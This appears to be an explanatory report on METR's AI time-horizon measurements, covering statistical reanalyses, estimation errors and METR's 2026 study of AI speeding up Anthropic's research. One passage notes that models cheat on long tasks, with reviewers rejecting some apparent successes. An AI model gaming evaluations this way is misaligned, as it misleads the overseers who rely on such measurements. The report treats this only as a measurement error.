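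For the May risk report, METR drew on a wider mix of evidence: six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used agents internally. METR found that agents were completing projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, such as reimplementing software or finding security holes. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement or working out what an adversary would do, abilities that a longer list of checkable tasks would not have measured.

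Kwa listed several cheaper ways to measure progress, including AI judges trained to estimate how long a task would take people, faster methods of collecting human data, and observations of real work. Many of these would not produce a figure in human hours. Kwa thought it plausible that in 2027 METR could tell whether AI was making people ten times as productive and whether AI research was on course to accelerate itself through software alone, but not whether a model's time horizon was longer than 200 hours.

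## What reanalyses of the data found in 2026

METR publishes the outcomes of its test runs and the human time for each task, so others can fit their own curves. Several did so in 2026, when a shortage of long tasks was making METR's newest estimates unreliable. Refitting can't make up for the missing tasks, but it can show which features of the graph depend on METR's statistical choices.

### How much the curve matters

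In his March 2026 note for METR explaining the curve-fitting mistake, Alexander Barry also tested the other assumptions behind the time horizons, starting with the shape of the curve.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. METR's fit scores errors logarithmically, so a failure that the curve gave a one-in-a-thousand chance counts ten times as much as one it gave an even chance. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the curve, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon.

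Barry showed that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry then fitted the results in eleven other ways. Some of the curves allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, one gave every model the same steepness, and a few averaged over tasks of similar length without assuming a particular shape. Across the fits, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by about 2. Most alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%. Dropping the weights on task families or leaving out the seconds-long SWAA questions changed horizons by less than 10%.

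Barry compared curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking its predictions against the hidden results. The curve with the same steepness (β) for all models predicted best. METR's published fits give each model its own β, so the flatter curve that lowered Opus 4.5's 80% horizon may be partly noise. If all models share one β, the 50% and 80% horizons necessarily grow at the same rate.

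Errors in the human task times worried Barry more. He couldn't remove them, so he added more random error, refitted the curve many times to see how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, and Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

The same correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so noisy human times may have made the end of the trend look too steep. The published horizons give a doubling time of 58 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes and Opus 4.5's was still five hours, the doubling time was about 120 days. Opus 4.5's horizon would probably shrink a little too, which would put the doubling time between those two figures.

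Even so, Barry ranked the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. Different tasks would change the passes and failures themselves, not just the curve fitted to them, and the mix matters a lot because there are so few tasks at each length. Barry's refits put Opus 4.6's time horizon between roughly 7 and 12 hours, a much narrower range than the bootstrap's 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra quotes.

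### Four shapes for one trend

METR estimates each model's horizon first and then draws a line through the estimates. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, did both steps at once with item response theory, the exam designers' method that METR's own approach resembles. In Moss's version, each model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a number a that measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones:

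log of the odds of success = a × (ability − difficulty)

A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random amount for each task, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. An AI model's ability follows a curve in its release date. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a broad range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows that range with the data. It produces credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with a stated probability, for quantities such as the doubling time and the date of a future milestone.

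Because difficulty follows the logarithm of human time, a straight-line rise in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. Moss fitted that line and three alternatives to the TH1.1 data: a quadratic curve that accelerates, a power law that can bend either way, and a saturating curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate.

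The table shows forecasts of when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Some readers of the AI Futures Project's forecasts associate a 125-year horizon with the automation of coding.

| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (steady exponential) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
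| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either level. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, but the data barely changed the range of dates Moss had assumed beforehand. The intervals are too narrow because Moss, like METR, had to treat the human task times as exact.

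Thomas Kwa replied under the post that METR's record goes back to 2019 and that the longer history should favour the straight line or a power law with a slight upward bend. Moss then refitted the four shapes to the old and new data combined. They still scored almost the same, although none fitted well around a kink that the older models added to the trend. The data up to early 2026 therefore can't settle whether growth is exponential or faster. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development will choose one of the upper curves, but the data neither support nor contradict that choice.

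Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that time horizons are levelling off. They fitted a single S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that its steepest point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

That date comes from fitting the horizons in minutes instead of their logarithms. An error of four minutes then counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes, as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 162 minutes, so the 2025 models almost entirely determine the result. The curve also has a ceiling a little above three hours, because an S-curve is at half its ceiling at its steepest point and leading models had horizons of about 100 minutes in June 2025. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December, seven weeks before the paper's date.

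Their second model has held up better, partly because it is harder to test. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the ability to reason at length before answering. Because the second curve is still climbing as the first flattens, their product can look like steady exponential growth. On this account, growth continues only as long as people keep finding new techniques as valuable as reasoning. The fit put the fastest growth in basic ability in November 2024 and in reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast tracked METR's line until about July 2026 and then flattened. By then METR had stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours, so the graph couldn't be used to tell which forecast was right. Ge and colleagues present the plateau as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth may continue.

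One argument for faster growth came from comparing models with people. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so requiring a model to succeed half the time on a very long task may hold it to a higher standard than people meet. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* replaced the fixed 50% with the success rate of METR's contractors, so that a model's horizon is the task length at which it does no better than they do. If the model's success rate falls faster than theirs as tasks get longer, the two curves cross at some length. That length increases as the model's curve flattens towards theirs, and there is no crossing once the curves are parallel. The title's figure of 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years, reflects only that the curves were nearly parallel.

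The number is very sensitive to which people are in the comparison, as the post's author conceded in the discussion, though a stronger human baseline moved the estimated date of human parity only from early to late 2026. The author's broader claim was that measuring at fixed success rates makes progress look slower than it is. That claim depends on models' curves getting flatter over time. A commenter who listed figures for OpenAI's recent models saw no consistent trend, while the author ran a regression and found one with a p-value of about 0.04. Barry's finding that a single steepness for all models predicts best is a reason to side with the commenter for now.

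### The quarrel over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. This claim depends on what the 80% refers to. It could be the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, which Moss calls the typical meaning, or on a random task of that length, which may be much easier or harder (the marginal meaning).

Suppose tasks of a given length come in three equally common kinds. A model's odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on the average kind, 16 times lower (20%) on the hard kind, and 16 times higher (98%) on the easy kind. Its success rate on a random task is then about 66%, because its rate on hard tasks is 60 percentage points below its rate on average ones, while its rate on easy tasks is only 18 points above. To succeed on 80% of random tasks, it would need shorter ones. At 50% the gains and losses cancel, so the 50% time horizon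 is the same whether it is defined by tasks of average difficulty or by random tasks.

Tasks of similar length in METR's suite vary widely in how hard they are for AI. In Moss's fit, a sizeable share of tasks were as hard for AI as tasks 22 times as long. The fit gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published 15 minutes. Moss interpreted METR's figure as a typical horizon and therefore concluded that METR was overstating what a user could expect.

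Kwa answered that METR's method is closer to the marginal kind. METR fits its curve to every attempt on every task, without calculating an average difficulty for each length, so the curve's shape already reflects the spread in difficulty. For the strongest model in the comparison, Moss's two figures were about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, while METR's was 42 minutes. Moss withdrew the statement that METR measures the typical horizon but doubted that it measures the marginal one.

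Barry had also built a Bayesian version of METR's model with the marginal definition, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. Two analyses with the same definition therefore differed by more than a factor of ten. Barry thought the cause was the tasks whose human times are only estimates. Moss had pooled these with the timed tasks, so errors in the estimates looked like real differences in difficulty and lowered the marginal horizon. METR's 80% horizons are therefore probably not overstated tenfold, but they are much less certain than its graph suggests. METR itself called the 80% horizon something of an afterthought in its January note.

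The dispute matters less for the pace of progress, because the choice of definition shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. On Moss's straight-line trend, the marginal definition delays a one-month 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030 but does not change the slope.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All these analyses assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 with a function f that converts human time into AI difficulty:

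log of the odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here t is the human time and α is the AI's ability. METR's method amounts to setting f(x) = x. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. Kwa had written in January that METR would prefer some kind of spline but had kept the simple curve partly so that readers could follow it. In March, Barry tried fitting a separate spline for each AI, without success. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline for all the AIs, so they had far more data to fit it with.

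Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for the fact that repeated runs tend to have the same result. If runs were independent, an AI's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. This happened 83% of the time, so running the same task again adds much less information than running a new one.

The spline is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks at the two ends of that range are about equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same size on METR's graph.

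The new fits predicted hidden results better than METR's approach on all 12 scores the two statisticians used. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

The line can therefore bend without any change in the pace of progress. Suppose ability grows at a constant pace that doubles the horizon every six months where f is straight, and suppose difficulty rises only a quarter as fast between 2 and 30 minutes. That stretch is 3.9 doublings long. Frontier models would cross it in about 6 months instead of 23, with the horizon doubling every month and a half, and then return to doubling every six months. The graph would show an acceleration followed by a slowdown.

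Frontier models crossed the real flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, when the trend first seemed to steepen. But METR's published horizons turn out to be largely free of the distortion. When Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted the abilities α to fit METR's scale, the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. Because METR fitted a straight line through the flat stretch, its horizons seem to be an accidental measure of general ability, expressed in hours.

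The trend since 2024 is therefore still steeper, but its meaning changes. An increase in α multiplies an AI's odds of success on every task by the same factor. With a β of 0.6, one doubling on METR's graph corresponds to multiplying those odds by about 1.5, and a shorter doubling time means that this improvement happens sooner. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that f could become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, where no tasks exist yet. A horizon measured there could jump after a small gain in ability or stall despite a large one, and a straight-line fit would not reveal either.

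### Errors in the human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on 29 November, reexamined the human task times that Moss and METR had treated as exact. It carried three sources of uncertainty in those times through to the final trend: the failed attempts that METR leaves out, the small number of people behind each average, and the guessed times for tasks that nobody completed.

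Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a published horizon of 10 hours might be 4 or 23. At a doubling time of four months, that is nearly five months of progress in either direction.

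The correction for failed attempts shifts the estimate in the opposite direction from Barry's correction for noise. Applying one after the other to Opus 4.6 would give about 10 or 11 hours, close to METR's published 12. The corrections come from separate analyses and may not combine this simply, but applying only one could make the estimate less accurate.

Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that more skilled people may have taken the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, but the available data can't test this. Those people would have finished faster than an ordinary contractor, so METR would have underestimated the length of its longest tasks. Because only the newest models get far with those tasks, their horizons would be underestimated too, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

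If the people who did 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did 4-minute tasks, with the difference growing evenly in between, the published series would show 7.9 doublings over that range instead of the true 8.9. A published doubling time of 4 months would then really be about 3.5 months. If the whole difference arose between 1 hour and 16 hours, the four published doublings over that range would really be five, and the doubling time there would be 3.2 months. If Witkin is right to worry that experts pull furthest ahead of contractors on long tasks, the published series would instead overstate the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data that would test the bias.

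### How long a bend takes to show

A stable estimate of the average slope doesn't guarantee quick notice of a change in it. Suppose the doubling time falls from 4 months to 2 on a particular day. After t months, the frontier has pulled away from the old line by

gap in doublings = t × (1/2 − 1/4) = t/4

If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the frontier would be about 19% above the old trend line after one month, too little to distinguish from noise, and 41% above it after two. After four months, the horizon would have quadrupled instead of doubled, putting it one doubling above the old line, a gap about the size of a single model's error bar.

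Ruling out an acceleration can take much longer than finding one. An acceleration shows up when the lower end of the interval around a new model's estimated time horizon is above the old trend line. For Opus 4.6, the lower end was 1.2 doublings below the estimate. Ruling out an acceleration requires the upper end to be below the faster trend line, and Opus 4.6's upper end was about 2.5 doublings above the estimate. The table gives the months needed for the two lines to be 1 and 2.5 doublings apart, starting from a doubling time of 4 months.

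| New doubling time | Gap of one doubling | Gap of 2.5 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 3.3 months |

A modest acceleration could take a year to prove and two and a half years to rule out. Several models released close together give a better estimate than one, because some of their errors are independent and tend to average out. Errors from the tasks themselves affect all the models, so averaging doesn't remove them. METR's publishing delay, a median of 36 days for the models it added in early 2026, extends the four months to about five.

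A gap of one doubling also doesn't show that the change will last. A single jump, like the one some readers saw at o3, would put the frontier one doubling above the old line and leave it there. If the doubling time has instead fallen to 2 months, the gap grows to two doublings after 8 months. Only then do the two explanations differ by one error bar, and by then the horizon is 16 times as long as when the change began.

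The test needs enough long tasks to follow the frontier that far. If the change had begun when Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of 12 hours, the frontier would have passed 16 hours, the limit of what METR trusted its suite to measure, in 25 days. By then the gap from the old trend line would have been a fifth of a doubling. METR would have had to measure a 48-hour horizon to see a gap of a full doubling, and a 192-hour horizon to tell a lasting change from a jump. The longest task in its suite takes about 30 hours.

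## METR's study of acceleration inside Anthropic, November 2026

By the summer of 2026, METR's suite could not show whether progress was speeding up, because the best models' time horizons had passed 16 hours, the longest METR trusted it to measure. From 12 August to 29 October, METR instead studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

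In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the argument inadequate, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic's report also relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much.

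### Why METR measured an index

METR could hardly have answered the question with time horizons, because measuring one requires running the model on tasks that people have been timed doing. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR based its study on records and interviews. It did not ask to run the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic gave it no access to them. METR's usual task suite was already too easy for the released models.

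Anthropic did have benchmark scores for its released and unreleased models, which it combined into an index called the AECI. This is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates with item response theory, the method Moss applied to METR's data. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models link those benchmarks. The index doesn't require timing humans on tasks, which is the most expensive part of measuring a time horizon.

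The index has no natural unit, however. A score of 180 does not correspond to any number of hours, so METR compared slopes. It divided the points gained per year since October 2025 by the points gained per year before then, which cancelled the units.

The ratio also roughly indicates how time horizons would have changed. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. If that relationship holds, a slope 1.9 times as steep divides the doubling time by 1.9. If a company's horizons had been doubling every four months, they would now double about every two.

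### What METR did and found

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

METR's graph of AECI scores includes several unreleased models under labels such as "Model 2", "Model 3 Early" and "Model 4". METR dated each one from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates exclude the delay before public release, which METR's horizon graph cannot show.

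AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. dprkay puts the recent rate at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. If the index places the hardest benchmarks too far apart, steady progress through them will look like an acceleration. Gregory Lewis's objection that such indexes cannot show how many times better one model is than another therefore applies to the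 study's central figure.

Including models from all developers also lowered the ratio, to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR's conclusion that progress had doubled was a judgment based partly on evidence it could not publish. METR would not have been surprised by a ratio closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous.

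METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one.

The 80% figure was a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

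### What an outside reader can check

METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

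The steps of METR's argument therefore differ a great deal in how far outsiders can test them:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores began rising faster in late 2025 | Scores of released models | Compare them with Epoch AI's own index |
| The faster rise has lasted | Scores of unreleased models | Refit the published points, but not repeat the tests |
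| Faster growth in compute was not the cause | Anthropic's internal records | Rely on METR |
| AI causes most of the extra speed now | Interviews and largely redacted data | Rely on METR |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration next year | Redacted analysis | Rely on METR |

METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to tell by how much.

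Several disclosures affect how far to trust that judgment. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. A member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR added that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

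### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second is that AI plausibly caused the change, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

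In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted parts, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

The second condition is easier to satisfy. METR's 80% figure is uncertain, but the policy requires only that the explanation be plausible. The first condition is less clearly met, and METR used a different baseline from the policy's. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have been progressing relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger. If the company had once sustained a pace 20% faster than METR's baseline, a doubling measured by METR would be only a 1.7-fold increase by the policy's standard. On observed progress alone, Cotra's conclusion is reasonable but not certain.

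Anthropic's earlier figures had also been close to a twofold speed-up. According to Brinsa, the public version of the company's August risk report put the research speed-up from AI below twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

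On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Cotra and Anthropic agreed that the company had met the threshold, but for different reasons. A rule that counts expectations can give an earlier warning, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts because they were among the redacted material.

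Cotra also estimated how much research labour would have to speed up to produce the doubling. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. In Cotra's simple model, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times, and perhaps ten times to sustain the faster pace.

In informal polls where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times faster. That seems to fit with the figure of 10 but adds little to the case. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the developers in its 2025 trial had believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

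### A late reasoning boost

Soon after METR published, the blogger nostalgebraist used *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, to offer a different account of the trend break. The industry's best ECI scores had begun rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. nostalgebraist separated the scores by company and found that this acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

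Each company had sped up only once, by a similar amount, at different times. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling in speed on top of the first, it should have left the frontier rising at four times its original rate. nostalgebraist asked why the Anthropic break should not be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. Nobody had attributed the 2024 break to AI agents, because the agents of that time were not good enough.

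This account fits the public data well and is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. dprkay quotes one Anthropic researcher whose preferred explanation was a non-AI factor that the company had redacted. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could reason before answering, in February 2025, eight months before the break. The account can therefore be right only if Anthropic had the technique for some time before using it on a large enough scale to change the slope.

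METR's finding about compute does not settle the question for outsiders, because a company can spend a larger share of its computing power on reinforcement learning while its total grows at the usual rate. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, which could show whether this happened there, but METR's readers did not see those figures.

Both explanations could also be true. Reinforcement learning could have started the faster trend and AI assistance could be sustaining it, which is close to METR's own description. If AI is compounding its own progress, the slope should eventually steepen further. A one-time gain from training would instead leave the slope constant or let it fall as the easy improvements run out.

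The first new evidence came in early December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which is mainly about how well Anthropic's models predict text before reinforcement learning, mentioned an internal model with an AECI of 186.3. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), Lifland, who is not the Lifland of the AI 2027 forecast, compared this with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. At 29 points a year, the 6.9-point gap equals about three months of progress.

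Commenters in the thread thought the new model was on trend. One calculated that Anthropic's best internal score had risen 4.5 points in about two months, or 27 a year, but warned that Anthropic might have changed the weighting between its reports. The faster pace had therefore continued, with no sign of further acceleration, and both explanations remain possible.

Another objection is that OpenAI's models were not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI explained most of Anthropic's doubling, it should be speeding up research at OpenAI too (Grendel1209, 2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*). OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens as in July, but the number of experiments each one ran had nearly levelled off. This is a weak reason for caution about the 80% figure, because a shortage of computing power could limit the number of experiments while researchers got more out of each.

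### A larger model family

Anthropic sells its models in several sizes, and Opus was the largest until 2026. The Mythos family, which began with Mythos Preview in April, is larger. A bigger model could raise the scores once without changing how quickly the company improves its models afterward.

A single jump can look very much like a steeper slope. If scores rise by 15 points a year and jump once by J points halfway through the year, a straight line fitted to many evenly spaced models from that year has a slope of

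15 + 1.5 × J points a year

A jump of about nine points would produce a slope of 29 even if the underlying pace had not changed. The scores of later models would distinguish a jump from a faster pace, because after a jump they would go back to rising at 15 points a year.

The unreleased models continue the steeper rise, which is evidence against a single step at Mythos. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the safety report on an earlier Haiku model. METR's access mattered most on this question, because the same analysis of public releases would not have settled it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone looking only at the public models could defend the idea of a single step.

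dprkay then tested a mixture, allowing both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The jump fitted well, and the slope after it was still 1.63 times as steep as before. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model gave 1.69. On these fits, the larger family explains about a quarter to a third of the measured acceleration, and the rest remains.

Leaving Mythos out leads to the same conclusion. The line through Anthropic's other leading models had recently been rising by about 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 for Mythos models. dprkay suspects that the smaller models were catching up by learning from the outputs of the larger ones. If so, these models are not independent evidence of faster research, and their pace cannot last, because their line would soon cross the Mythos line.

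dprkay's own conclusion was that Anthropic had reached twice its old pace only recently, after running at about 1.5 times for much of 2026. The few points on the graph, with their wide error bars, can't distinguish this gradual rise from a single break in October 2025. The two imply quite different things, though, since only the gradual one would mean that the acceleration was still building.

### Several companies, one frontier

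METR's horizon graph records the longest horizon that any company's model has reached, so it can hide a change at one company. If a company that is behind the leader starts to improve faster, the frontier does not bend until that company takes the lead:

months until the frontier bends = leader's lead in doublings ÷ (1/d₁ − 1/d₂)

Here d₁ is the faster company's new doubling time in months and d₂ is the leader's. If the leader is one doubling ahead and doubles its horizon every four months, a rival that starts doubling every two months needs four months to catch up. If the lead is two doublings, the rival needs eight months. Until then, the graph looks the same as it would without the rival's speedup, even though AI may already be accelerating research at that company.

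The graph can also bend upwards when no company has sped up. Suppose one company's models have a horizon of 8 hours that doubles every 7 months, and another's have a horizon of 2 hours that doubles every 3.5 months. The second company takes the lead after 14 months, and the doubling time of the frontier halves. When each company's trend is steady, a change of leader can only bend the frontier upwards, because the company that overtakes is always the faster one.

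Both errors could have affected the trend of 2025 and 2026. From o3's release in April 2025 until November, the record-setting models on METR's graph came from OpenAI and xAI. Claude Opus 4.5 then took the lead, within weeks of the break in Anthropic's AECI scores, and Anthropic set most of the records that followed. The steeper line after that date could reflect Anthropic speeding up, Anthropic overtaking its rivals, or both, and the record-setting models alone don't show which. nostalgebraist's breakdown of the ECI by company suggests that both happened.

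METR could draw a separate line for each company, but each line would be based on fewer models. Between the break in October 2025 and the end of METR's measurements in May 2026, the main Anthropic models on its graph were Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview's time horizon, so there are only two measured points for estimating the company's new slope.

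## The second task suite, November 2026

On 20 November 2026, two weeks after its study of Anthropic, METR published its first new time horizons since May. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models with a second task suite, TH2, and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays The Information's reporting that METR found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

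### Week-long tasks and estimated times

The longest tasks in TH1.1 took people about 30 hours, and METR did not trust horizons above 16 hours. A horizon of one work week, about 40 hours, would therefore have been an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the old suite. METR responded by adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

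Timing people on such tasks is expensive. The human attempts behind the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total, enough for only 63 attempts at a 40-hour task. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, and so does the time needed for each attempt at a task as long as the frontier horizon. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, compared with about 29% in TH1.1.

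Tasks with long estimates tend to be shorter than estimated, even when the estimators have no bias. Suppose true task lengths are spread around 8 hours, with a standard deviation of two doublings, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the truth, as METR found for its own researchers. A task estimated at 64 hours is more likely to be a shorter task with a high estimate than a longer task with a low one, because shorter tasks are more common. Its expected length (on a logarithmic scale) is about 29 hours. If four independent estimates averaged 64 hours, the expected length would be about 49 hours, because their errors would partly cancel. Averaging would not remove an error that all four estimators shared.

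An error of this kind would affect the newest models most. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February. Going from 12 hours to 40 is 1.7 doublings, but if the estimates for the long tasks were twice the true times, the real horizon would be 20 hours and the gain only 0.7 doublings. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in human times changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that result does not establish that the effect would be as small for a suite in which most human times are estimates.

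Cheating is another source of error at these lengths. If reviewers rejected 16% of successes in the new suite, METR's minimum figure for the old suite's longest tasks, and arrived at a horizon of 40 hours, accepting every success would have given a horizon of about 76 hours. This assumes that β, the steepness of the curve, is 0.6. The difference is more than three months of progress at the new rate.

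### Joining the new tasks to the old series

In January, METR changed short tasks as well as long ones, and much of the steepening since 2023 came from lower horizons for GPT-4. Adding only very long tasks should change the early estimates much less. GPT-4's horizon under TH1.1 was 3.5 minutes. If β was 0.6, the fitted curve already predicted a 2% chance of success on a 40-hour task, so failures on such tasks would barely change the estimate.

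Opus 4.6 had a predicted success rate of about 33% on a 40-hour task, so its actual results on tasks of that length could move its horizon a long way in either direction. The new tasks add information where the old suite had the least, but any fault in them would affect almost only the newest horizon estimates, which are the ones that would show a takeoff.

In October, Nguyen and Fithian advised readers to interpret time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. The update includes such diagnostics and a section of robustness checks. One useful check is whether success rates fall with task length along the fitted curve. A model with a horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6 should succeed on about 72% of 8-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 30% of 160-hour tasks.

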